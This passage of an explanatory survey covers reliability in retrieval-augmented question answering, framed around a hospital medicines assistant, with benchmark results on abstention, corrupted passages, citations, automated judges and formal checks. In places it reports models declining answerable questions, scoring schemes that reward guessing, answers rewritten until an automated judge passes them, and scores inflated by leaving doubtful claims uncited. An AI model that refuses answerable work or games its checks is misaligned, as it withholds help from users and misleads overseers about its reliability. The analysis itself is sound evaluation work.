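Joren and colleagues therefore combined two signals, the sufficiency label *s* (1 or 0) and the model's own estimate *c* of the chance that its answer is right. A logistic regression, fitted to questions with known outcomes, turns them into a score:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1c+b_2s)}}$$

The system answers only if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of answers, but a larger share of them should be correct. On HotpotQA, adding the sufficiency label raised the accuracy of Gemma's answers by more than 10% at the strictest thresholds, compared with using confidence alone. On MuSiQue, adding the label made no difference for Gemma.

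Training a model to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples after replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 that had insufficient context. Its abstention rate on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% to 2.2%, and its rate of false answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Training without any "I don't know" examples reduced abstention to zero, so the other examples had apparently taught the model always to answer.

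*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 newer models on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The system could search the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025. That version contained the answers to 700 of the questions, and the other 300 concerned features that the wiki documented only later.

One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer is 4, but the old wiki lists only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist and so gave 0 points. Thakur and colleagues count a claim that the item does not exist as a failure, even without a number, because the passages give no basis for the claim. A hospital system making the same error might tell a nurse that a newly licensed drug does not exist.

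Giving the models five retrieved passages raised the average rate of correct abstention from 17.1% to 56.4%. Joren and colleagues, by contrast, found that models abstained less with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate, for example, fell from 84% to 52%. Their rates cover all questions, including many that the retrieved text had made answerable, so part of that fall was an improvement.

More thorough searching made the models in *DeclineCraft* less likely to abstain. When they could request up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Adding query rewriting and reranking also reduced correct abstention in all 12 models tested. This is probably because better searches find passages that look more relevant. GPT-OSS 120B, for instance, first declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur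 Cube, then searched again and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The nurse's assistant could make the same mistake with the Horizant table.

The models failed to abstain properly on 43.6% of unanswerable questions after one search and on 53.6% after several. At those rates, the extra searches would have to reduce P(missing) by almost a fifth to keep the first term of the bound from rising.

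Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. A hospital that upgrades its language model therefore can't assume that the new one will be better at abstaining when evidence is missing.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that telling small models to abstain works well when evidence is missing, but not when it is misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) creates misleading passages by replacing the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. Such a passage still seems to answer the question, so nothing in the context indicates that the model should abstain.

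The passages may also cover only part of a question. If the nurse asks what the maximum dose is and what to do on dialysis days, and the passages give only the dose, the assistant should answer the first part and decline to answer the second. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* notes that earlier tests score one answer per question, so they don't show whether a model does this.

### The cost of declining too often

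Models can also abstain when they have the evidence. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* found that in a third of one commercial product's failures in pilot runs, the product abstained even though the retrieved text contained the answer. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, training a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain raised its correct abstention rate from 35.7% to 89.3%, but it then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

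Retrieval can also stop a model from using what it learned in training. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a research assistant built on Qwen3.6, which abstained on 22.6% of questions without retrieval and on 74.9% when it received five abstracts. If the relevant document was not among the five, the model tended to treat the information as unavailable. This lowered its score, but a hospital would probably want this behaviour for questions about drug doses.

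Whether an abstention counts as a failure depends on the scoring. Many accuracy scores give one point for a correct answer and none for a false answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability *p* of guessing correctly, guessing earns *p* points on average, so it is never worse than abstaining. The accuracy score in *DeclineCraft* works this way, although Thakur and colleagues report abstention separately.

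Suppose two assistants are each asked 1,000 questions, 200 of which lack evidence, and both answer the other 800 correctly. One abstains on the 200 and scores 80%. The other guesses on them, gets 50 right and scores 85%, but also gives 150 false answers. A developer who trains or selects models for the highest score will favor the second.

Deducting points for false answers changes the incentive. If a false answer costs *c* points, guessing pays on average only when

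$$p-c(1-p)>0\quad\Rightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9 points, only if it is more than 90% likely. The hospital has to choose the penalty, because the right penalty depends on how much worse a wrong dose is than no dose.

### When the passages are wrong

In the hardest case for abstention, the passage answers the question clearly but incorrectly. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, measured how much different errors in the documents reduce accuracy. They started from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and turned each of 14,042 questions into a short reference article that gave the right option. A language model then wrote 12 corrupted versions of each article, covering four kinds of error at three levels of severity:

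- Factual corruption replaces the right answer with a wrong one.
- Contradiction keeps the right answer but adds a statement that a different option is correct.
- Numeric typo drops, adds or swaps a digit in the right answer.
- Relevance poisoning adds two or three off-topic sentences and leaves the answer alone.

For factual corruption, the subtle version uses the wrong option that is easiest to confuse with the right one, and the obvious version uses a clearly inferior option. Contradictions are hedged in the subtle version and blunt in the obvious one.

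Five models answered the same 700 questions under 15 conditions: the 12 kinds of corruption, clean documents, a mixture of all the documents, and no documents. The search method stayed the same and returned up to five documents. The prompt contained no warning that documents might be wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severity levels for conditions that had them.

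| Documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Relevance poisoning | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Numeric typo | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Factual corruption | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
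| Mixture | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

All five models scored close to 100% accuracy with clean documents, so such a test would hardly distinguish them. Factual corruption lowered accuracy by 25 to 71 percentage points and left every model less accurate than it was with no documents. Llama's accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Contradictions lowered accuracy by 10.5 to 67 points.

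Typos lowered scores by at most 10 points and off-topic sentences by at most 5, but these drops were small partly because of the experiment's design. The articles with typos still gave the letter of the correct option, and answers were scored only by letter. A formulary entry has no such letter, so if it gives 70 mg instead of 700 mg, the passage contains nothing else the assistant could use to correct the dose.

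Models that answered better without documents did not reliably resist errors in the documents they received. Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 points higher than Opus 4.6 without documents but 45 points lower under factual corruption. Sonnet 4 had the highest score without documents, yet factual corruption lowered its score by 47 points. Opus 4.6, the newest of the five models, resisted errors best, but five models are too few to establish that newer models do better.

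Severity mattered less than the kind of error. For factual corruption, severity changed each model's score by no more than about 3 points. For contradictions, four models did worst at the middle level. Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% there and about 56% at the subtle and obvious levels. Nobody checked whether people would rank the severities the same way, so the pattern may come from the model that wrote the contradictions.

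In the mixture, about 79% of the retrieved documents were corrupted, but the models did much better than under factual corruption alone, probably because a correct article was often among the five. A formulary with one entry per drug has no second copy to compare, so a hospital that tests an assistant on a mixture of good and bad documents could greatly underestimate the effect of a single wrong entry.

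The bound counts every question with a wrong source as answered falsely, but Opus 4.6 answered about 75% of such questions correctly. If the same held for the formulary, an error rate of 0.5% would lead to false answers on only about 0.13% of questions. But MMLU questions are public and probably appear in the models' training data, so the models may well have memorized the right answers. They are less likely to have memorized a hospital's own rules or a dose that changed last month.

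### When the passages conflict with the model's memory

Early experiments gave different results on whether models follow a passage or their training when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that when a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages with wrong ones, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. A 2024 study by Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. One explanation is that when only a name is swapped, the rest of the passage still contains clues that the name is wrong.

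Jeripity Venkata tested newer models with 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. Each time, the model received one confident but false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. In one condition, the model saw the sentence with the question. In another, it answered from memory before it saw the sentence. In a smaller test with 100 of the questions, the model was told which source to use. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer.

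| Model | Sentence shown with the question | After its own answer, little-known subject | After its own answer, well-known subject | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 100% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 100% | 71% |
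| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 100% | 51% |

The instruction made the largest difference. Every model repeated the false sentence when told to use only the document, even for facts it could otherwise state reliably. Retrieval systems commonly give this instruction to keep the generator from inventing things, but it also leads the generator to repeat errors in the corpus. Most of the models were less likely to abandon a fact about a well-known subject once they had stated it.

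These were single invented sentences about films, books and similar subjects, while real passages contain more evidence for and against a claim. The models also didn't always know the right answer beforehand. GPT-5.5, the best of them, answered 62% of the questions correctly without a document.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that contexts were least persuasive on facts that change over time or are disputed, and that this mattered more than a fact's popularity. Popularity was the better predictor in Jeripity Venkata's data, but most of those facts were stable. If the first result holds for medicines, a model trained on the old metformin labels might fail to follow the new one when it is retrieved, even though current information is the main reason for using retrieval.

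### Should the generator follow its passages?

A generator that always follows its passages is easier to certify, because when the evidence is complete, only errors in the corpus can make its answers false. But it repeats all of those errors. A generator that overrides passages can correct some of them, but it can also replace a correct drug dose in a passage with a wrong one from its training.

Suppose a share *e* of questions depend on a wrong passage. The generator corrects a share *r* of these, but it also wrongly overrides a share *s* of the correct passages. Its rate of false answers is then

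$$e(1-r)+(1-e)s$$

A generator that always follows its passages has a rate of *e*, so overriding reduces the number of false answers only if

$$s<\frac{e\,r}{1-e}$$

Letting the generator override the passages it receives is less useful when the corpus is more accurate. With *e* = 0.5% and *r* = 75%, *s* has to be below 0.38%, or about one correct passage in 265. With *e* = 10%, as there might be in a poorly maintained corpus, and the same *r*, *s* can be as high as 8.3%.

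Certifying a generator that overrides passages also requires measuring *r* and *s*, which depend on what the model remembers. A hospital's assistant might correct errors about common drugs but not rare ones, and a new version of the model could change *r* and *s* even if the formulary stayed the same.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) argues that existing methods lean towards either the context or the model's memory. The assistant could instead report the disagreement by giving the formulary's 1,400 mg, warning that the figure looks too high for this patient, and referring the nurse to a pharmacist. The nurse could then see which claim has a source. But if too many warnings were false, nurses would probably start to ignore them.

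### When the evidence is there but hard to use

A correct passage doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the generator may have to combine it with others, read a table or notice an exception. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tests these skills with 54 questions about invented companies, products and people, so that a model cannot answer from memory. Each question comes with at least eight passages in random order, some irrelevant but similar in wording. The benchmark also repeats the 54 questions without the relevant passages and adds six more questions with contradictory or incomplete evidence.

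The table gives results for the English version. "Combining" means collecting facts from several passages, "reasoning" means calculating or drawing a conclusion that no passage states, and "wording" means matching a question to different terms or to a numerical range.

| Model | Combining | Reasoning | Wording | Tables | Abstained correctly | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
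| GPT-5 | 83% | 74% | 90% | 84% | 93% | 9% |
| o3 | 83% | 87% | 90% | 81% | 83% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 83% | 90% | 88% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 57% | 60% | 52% | 97% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 26% | 50% | 32% | 83% | 22% |

None of the 15 models tested reached 90% overall. Claude Sonnet 4 was best at abstaining, but it also declined more than a third of the questions it could have answered, which explains much of its low score on tables. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The scores are also imprecise. For example, only 12 questions tested combining, so one answer changes that score by 8 points.

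The individual errors are more informative. One question asked for the prices of three companies' meeting rooms. Only one company's price list had notes that affected the price, and the model ignored them and gave the basic fee. A generator would make the same kind of mistake if it gave gabapentin's general maximum dose and missed the note on kidney function, even with the whole entry in the context.

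Nearly all the models struggled with tables that were too long for one passage, even though Itai and colleagues had repeated the column headings in each piece. The pieces arrived in random order, so the models often failed to recognize that they belonged to the same table and declined to answer. Some models also got units wrong. In Japanese, they often wrote "760 million yen" instead of 7.6 billion.

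Three questions had passages that contradicted each other. Claude Sonnet 4 identified the conflict in all three, while many of the other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest. Three questions are too few to estimate a rate, but the result is consistent with the large losses from contradictions that Yang and colleagues found.

Irrelevant text seems to do less harm if it is clearly off topic. In *RAGSTRESS*, adding off-topic sentences lowered most models' scores by about one point or less. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* found that making the context worse while keeping the questions answerable reduced exact matches only from 56.9% to 54.9% among the questions a small model answered. The Sulfur Cube error involved a passage about something very similar, and good retrievers tend to return such passages.

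Putting the passages in random order prevents a test from favouring models that rely most on the first passage, but it also hides the effect of position. To measure that effect, a tester would have to place the same passage at the beginning, middle and end of the context and compare the answers.

In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 6,000 questions about financial, economic and policy reports. Half of the questions required several facts. They added typos and irrelevant details to the questions, reworded the documents, and removed the sentence that contained the answer. GPT-4.1 responded as required in 64.5% of cases when they changed only the question and in 43.8% when they changed only the document. All nine models handled changes to questions better than changes to documents. Questions that required several facts were usually harder than those that required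 one. Larger models did not always do better, as Qwen3-14B scored slightly higher overall than Qwen3-32B.

When the passages don't contain the answer, Zeng and colleagues require a model that knows it to give it anyway, while Itai and colleagues require the model to abstain. If the kidney table is missing and the assistant gives "700 mg" from memory, it passes Zeng's test and fails Itai's. A vendor's robustness score is therefore hard to interpret unless the hospital knows which rule the tester used.

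The hospital could run a similar experiment on its own formulary. A pharmacist would take questions from the log and prepare four contexts for each, one with the correct entry, one without it, one with a changed dose, and one with the entry for a similar drug added. The context without the correct entry measures how often the assistant answers without evidence, and the one with the changed dose shows whether it repeats an error. The context with the correct entry gives an estimate of P(departs) for ordinary questions, as long as it otherwise matches what the assistant would normally receive. If the assistant departs from the correct entry on 18 of 600 randomly chosen questions, the estimate is 3%, with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 4.4%.

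## Checks on finished answers: quotations, citations and automated judges

If the medicines assistant departs from a correct entry on 3% of questions, a nurse can't tell whether the answer she is reading is one of the 3% unless someone checks it. The operator can check each answer before the nurse sees it and hold it back if it fails, or check a sample afterwards to estimate how often answers fail. The simplest checks compare two strings of text, while others rely on a second language model's judgement.

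### Exact quotations

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built an early system that could not misquote its sources. Their 280-billion-parameter model, GopherCite, received web pages found through Google Search. It wrote an answer, the title of a page and a quotation from that page, separated by special markers. Once the model opened a quotation, the software allowed only text that matched the page exactly. Without this restriction, the largest model quoted perfectly only about 75% of the time after its first round of training.

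In another design, sometimes called deterministic quoting, the generator gives only a passage's label and the software copies the text from the corpus. A third option is to let the generator write the quotation and have the software compare it with the source text afterwards. The comparison has to ignore differences in line breaks and spacing but catch a changed digit or a missing "not". If the software compares the quotation with a signed corpus, the nurse also knows that the words come from the formulary the auditor checked.

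But a string comparison will accept any exact quotation, even one that has little to do with the answer. Menick and colleagues paired reference answers to a set of questions from Natural Questions with evidence chosen in different ways. Raters then judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the evidence was enough to convince them of it. The share of answers that passed both tests was 3.5% with a random sentence as evidence, 19% with the first sentence, 51% with the sentence whose words best matched the question and answer, and 83.5% with the evidence that came with the data set.

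GopherCite chose its evidence by writing up to 64 candidate answers to each question and having a second model, trained on people's preferences, pick one. Raters accepted 80% of its answers to the Natural Questions set and 67% of its answers to questions that asked for an explanation. When it declined to answer the third of questions where its confidence was lowest, these figures rose to 90% and 80%.

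The system did much worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.4% were true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gives the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a plot summary of *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations are exact and neither source is wrong, but the sources describe an advertising slogan and the plot of a novel, so they don't show that the answers are true.

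A quotation can also mislead by leaving out a condition. Suppose the formulary contains the sentence "A dose of 1,400 mg a day is acceptable if creatinine clearance is at least 30 ml/min." The words "A dose of 1,400 mg a day is acceptable" occur in it exactly, so they pass the check, but the nurse's patient has a clearance of 20 ml/min and doesn't meet the omitted condition. Requiring the software to quote whole sentences would fix this case, but it would not help if the formulary put the condition in the next sentence or in a heading above the table. The nurse should therefore be able to open the passage around the quotation.

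### Whether the source supports the claim

Most answers paraphrase their sources, so a string comparison can't check them. Instead, an evaluator splits the answer into claims, pairs each claim with the source cited for it, and decides whether the source supports the claim.

All three steps can go wrong. Suppose the assistant writes, "The maximum is 700 mg a day [2]. Give it as a single dose and watch for drowsiness [5]." The first sentence leaves out the drug and the patient's kidney function. The evaluator has to restore both from the question, since passage 2 might give 700 mg as the limit for a different drug or a different level of kidney function. The second sentence contains two claims, and passage 5 may support only one.

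Researchers usually summarize the results as citation precision, the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to, and citation recall, the share of statements that have a supporting citation. An answer can have perfect precision without citing a source for the only fact the user wanted. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, the question is how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*, and the answer is that in the novel *The Choice* she is in a coma for three months. The answer has two citations after "novel", three after the title and none after "three months". If all five citations support the statements they are attached to, its precision is 100%.

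Support also comes in degrees. In *Reason and Verify*, Khan, Rodriguez and Queudot (2026) have a biomedical question-answering system tie each part of its reasoning to a specific passage of evidence. They sort the results into eight categories that separate explicit from implicit support. The kidney table supports 700 mg for the nurse's patient only implicitly, because the reader has to place the patient's clearance of 20 in the 15–29 band. A strict evaluator might reject the claim because 20 isn't in the table, while a lenient one might accept a longer chain of inference that contains a mistake.

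### Real sources that don't contain the claim

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested how often cited claims fail in longer conversations. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, so each conversation had three turns. The researchers instructed the tested model to cite a source for its factual claims in every turn.

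Outside programming, a claim failed if the cited work did not exist or was cited with the wrong details (a reference failure), or if the work did not support the claim (a content failure). For example, one model cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, to support the claim that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but it requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

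To limit costs, Fan and colleagues scored 100 conversations in each of these three fields and up to five claims per reply. The next table shows their results for research questions. They report the reference failures and the total. The middle column, the total minus the reference failures, is the share of claims that cited a real work that did not support them.

| Model | Reference failed | Real source, unsupported claim | All failed claims |
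|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Web search removed about four-fifths of the reference failures for both models. It halved the other kind of failure for Opus 4.5 but hardly changed it for GPT-5.2. A reader who only checked that the linked pages exist would judge GPT-5.2 with search to be about 94% reliable, although more than half of its claims failed.

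One cause may be that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are mainly available in that format. Fan and colleagues also noticed that Claude cited many more encyclopedia-like sources, while GPT more often cited research papers. Opus 4.5 may therefore have done better partly because it cited pages it could read.

In the other fields, the benefit of search varied. On medical guidelines, search reduced the share of failed claims from 85.6% to 29.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 74.0% to 48.8% for GPT-5.2. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's share of failed claims rose slightly with search, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

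Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply also reappeared later in the conversation. If the nurse asks a follow-up question, the assistant's earlier answer becomes part of the context, and the generator may treat a wrong dose in that answer as evidence.

These percentages measure whether references support the claims they accompany, not whether the claims are true. The questions were deliberately hard, and half of those on research concerned papers with only 5 to 30 citations. A system that searches a hospital's own formulary has fewer ways to fail, and models released since may do better. However, the scores could be too high in one respect, because the evaluation covered only claims with a reference, and a model could improve its score by leaving doubtful claims uncited.

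### Whether the cited source produced the answer

Some systems write the answer first and search for sources afterwards, so their citations can't reflect how the answer was produced. GopherCite had the passages from the start, but it wrote its answer before it chose a quotation. Menick and colleagues note that their method doesn't guarantee that GopherCite based its claim on the quotation.

Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for retrieval. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. From each answer they took a short cited phrase, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They added the phrase to a different document, where it had no factual context, and asked the question again. If the model now cited that document for the phrase, it had probably matched words instead of drawing on the content.

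The phrase came up again in 63–70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. So planting the phrase rarely led the model to cite an unrelated document, but often led it to cite one on the right topic.

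The 57% applies to documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, so it is not the share of ordinary citations whose source played no part in the answer. The experiment also covered only one model, and adding text to a document may have changed how the model reached its answer. A more direct test is to change the relevant fact in the cited passage. If the kidney table were changed to 800 mg and the assistant still answered "700 mg" and cited the table, the figure must have come from somewhere else.

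A nurse who opens the citation and finds 700 mg there has what she needs, however the assistant produced the answer. The hospital has more reason to care how it did. If the assistant has been answering from memory, its citations will look fine until the formulary changes, and its answers may then be out of date.

### How well automated judges agree with people

People are too slow to check every answer. In a study by Fan and colleagues, two postgraduate students needed around 10 hours to extract and check the claims in ten replies, because they had to understand the cited papers first.

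The automated judge in *HalluHard* extracts the claims and searches the web for each one, in up to five rounds, until it has enough evidence. It downloads the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs, keeps roughly the 1,500 most relevant words, and checks separately whether the reference is right and whether it supports the claim. An older judge, SAFE, uses only the short snippets from search results, so it can reject a true claim when the evidence is further down the page.

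Fan and colleagues compared three judges with the labels that the two students agreed on, for about 120 claims from the ten replies.

| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on support |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| *HalluHard* judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The judges were good at checking whether a reference was right but less good at checking whether it supported the claim, though lack of support is the more common failure. On support, the best and worst judges differed by about seven claims, so the ranking is uncertain. The students also disagreed with each other on 7.5% of the claims. When labels are a matter of opinion, a judge can't be expected to match them more closely than people match each other.

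Showing a judge examples can improve it. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how the company Vectara has ranked language models since 2023 by how often they add unsupported content. The company found limitations in existing detection methods, so it built FaithJudge, which gives a language model a varied pool of unsupported statements marked by people. The paper reports that this substantially improves the automated evaluation. The examples have to resemble the errors the judge has to detect, and a pool of marked news summaries might not help it detect errors in dose tables.

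High agreement can hide a serious weakness when most answers are good. Suppose a pharmacist and a judge check the same 400 answers from the medicines assistant for support, with these results:

| | Pharmacist passes | Pharmacist fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 360 | 20 | 380 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 364 | 36 | 400 |

The judge and the pharmacist agreed on 376 answers, or 94%, but the judge caught only 16 of the 36 bad answers the pharmacist found. A judge that passed every answer would agree with her on 91%. A vendor should therefore report how many bad answers the judge misses and how many good ones it rejects, as well as the overall agreement.

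An automated judge may also be most likely to miss the errors that the generator tends to make. If the generator confuses the Horizant table with the gabapentin table because they look alike, a judge built on a similar language model may well make the same mistake.

### Correcting the judge with a human sample

A biased judge can still help measure an average, as long as people check some of the same answers. ARES, a framework for evaluating retrieval-augmented systems, uses a method called prediction-powered inference to correct the verdicts of its automated judges in this way.

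Suppose the judge passes 94% of 10,000 answers. The hospital also draws the 400 answers in the table at random from the same kind of questions. On those, the judge passes 95% and the pharmacist passes 91%, so the judge is too lenient by about 4 percentage points. Subtracting this from the judge's overall result gives the corrected estimate:

$$94\%-(95\%-91\%)=90\%$$

In general, let *f* be the judge's verdict on an answer and *y* the human verdict, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With *N* answers that only the judge has checked and *n* that both have checked, the estimate is

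$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j-y_j)$$

The first term is the judge's average and the second is its average error. If the two samples are independent, the variances of the two terms add up:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(f-y)}{n}$$

In the example, the first variance is 0.94 × 0.06 ≈ 0.056, which becomes negligible when divided by 10,000. The second variance is about 0.058, because the judge and the pharmacist disagreed on 24 of 400 answers, and it is divided by only 400. The human sample therefore contributes about 96% of the total variance. The 95% margin of error is 2.4 percentage points, so the true share of supported answers is probably between 87.6% and 92.4%.

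Having the judge check a million answers instead of 10,000 would leave the margin at about 2.4 points, because it would make the judge's average more precise without showing how far that average is from the truth. That gap has to be estimated from human verdicts. If the pharmacist checked 1,600 answers instead of 400 and disagreed with the judge equally often, the margin would fall to about 1.3 points.

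The pharmacist's 400 verdicts alone would have given an estimate of 91%, with a margin of 2.8 points. So in this example, the 10,000 automated verdicts narrow the margin by less than half a point. A judge that disagreed with her less often would narrow it more, and a bad one can widen it. If the judge had passed all 36 bad answers and rejected 20 good ones, its pass rate would still be 95%, but the margin would be 3.7 points.

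The correction works only if the 400 answers are a random sample of the answers the estimate is about. If the hospital switches to another language model, the 4-point correction no longer applies, because the judge may miss the new model's errors more often. The formula also understates the uncertainty if the judge and the pharmacist never disagree in the sample. The second variance is then zero, just as the Wald interval has zero width after a perfect sample, even though the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75% for the disagreement rate.

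The method also assumes that the human verdicts are correct. If the pharmacist checks answers against the retrieved passages, the 90% is the share of answers that the passages support. To estimate the share that are true, she has to check them against the correct doses.

### Using a judge to hold answers back

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average, but it can't identify which of the answers the judge passed are bad. If the hospital used the judge in the table to block answers, 380 of the 400 would reach the nurses. Of those, 20 (5.3%) would be bad, compared with 9% without the judge. The judge would also block four good answers.

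Filice and colleagues treat this as a separate task, in which a system has to produce an answer and predict whether it is faithful to the passages. They define versions of precision and recall for the task and show, in theory and in experiments, that a system with better scores on these measures does better in applications that use a fallback. For the medicines assistant, the fallback might be to show the formulary page without generated text, or to refer the nurse to a pharmacist.

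The judge also makes errors, so the hospital has to test the assistant and the judge together. A developer who rewrites answers until the judge passes them can also make the judge less useful, because a growing share of the answers that pass contain errors it misses.

### Translating answers into logic

Some rules are precise enough for a computer to check answers against them using logic. A language model translates a policy document into logical rules and each answer into a logical statement. A program called a solver then works out whether the statement agrees with the rules. Amazon sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks.

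Let *c* be the patient's creatinine clearance and *m* the maximum daily dose of gabapentin in milligrams. The dosing table becomes

$$15\le c<30\Rightarrow m=700,\qquad 30\le c<60\Rightarrow m=1400,\qquad c\ge 60\Rightarrow m=3600$$

Suppose the assistant tells the nurse that the maximum for her patient is 1,400 mg. The translation consists of a fact, *c* = 20, and a claim, *m* = 1400. The solver first looks for values that satisfy the rules, the fact and the claim together. It finds none, because a clearance of 20 requires *m* = 700, so the answer contradicts the formulary.

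If the assistant says 700 mg, such values exist, but this only shows that the claim is possible. The solver then looks for values that satisfy the rules and the fact but make the claim false. There are none, so the claim follows from the rules. If the nurse hadn't given the patient's clearance, both searches would succeed, and the solver would report that the rules don't determine whether the claim is true.

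This verdict is a proof, unlike an automated judge's opinion. A correct solver can't reach the wrong conclusion from the rules and statement it is given, and an outsider can confirm the result by running another solver on the same input. The solver can also find faults in the policy. The Texas table has one band that ends at 29 and another that starts at 30, so a literal translation gives no maximum for a clearance of 29.5. A solver can find that gap before it affects a patient. It can also find contradictory rules, which matter because any claim can be proved from them.

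The proof applies only to the translation, which a language model usually writes. The risk of a mistranslation is manageable for the policy, because the hospital translates the dosing table only once and a pharmacist can review the rules and test them on known cases. But nobody reviews the translation of each new answer. For example, the assistant might tell the nurse that "the usual maximum is 3,600 mg". If the translation records this as a claim about her patient, the solver rejects it. If it records a claim about patients with normal kidneys, the solver correctly approves it, and the nurse gets a misleading answer along with a proof.

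An accuracy figure for such a checker measures how often its verdicts are right according to the policy, not how often the assistant's answers are true. The figure can also mean different things. Suppose 300 of 10,000 answers contradict the formulary. If a vendor's "99% accuracy" means that the checker rejects 99% of bad answers, three of the 300 get through. If it means that 99% of all verdicts are right, the checker could give 100 wrong verdicts and let through as many as 100 of the 300.

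One safeguard is to translate each answer several times and accept the result only if the solver finds the translations equivalent. This catches random slips, such as a "less than" where the answer implied "at most". It doesn't catch an error that every translation shares, which can happen when the answer is ambiguous and the model always reads it the same way. Requiring agreement also leaves more answers without a verdict, so the hospital has to decide whether nurses should see them.

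## Mathematical guarantees for the whole system

A solver can prove that one answer agrees with the formulary, but a hospital also wants to know how well the assistant will answer nurses' future questions. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, uses results on past questions to give a guarantee about later ones. It works with any retriever and any language model, even a poor one, as long as the later questions resemble the past ones in a precise sense.

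### How a threshold becomes a guarantee

Suppose the hospital wants the retriever to return the right passage for at least 95% of questions and will accept however many passages that takes. A pharmacist takes 99 questions from the log as a calibration set and marks the passage that answers each one. The software gives each question a nonconformity score, which is higher when the retriever matches the question less well with its right passage. The 95th smallest of the 99 scores becomes the threshold. For each new question, the software returns every passage that scores at or below the threshold.

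To see why this gives 95%, add a new question to the 99 old ones. If the 100 questions are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the statistics, the score of the new question's right passage is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 95% chance of being among the 95 lowest, and in that case it can't be above the threshold. In general, if α is the failure rate the hospital will accept and there are *n* calibration questions, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, where

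$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(\text{right passage returned})\ge 1-\alpha$$

A target of 95% needs at least 19 calibration questions. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n*, and the retriever has to return everything.

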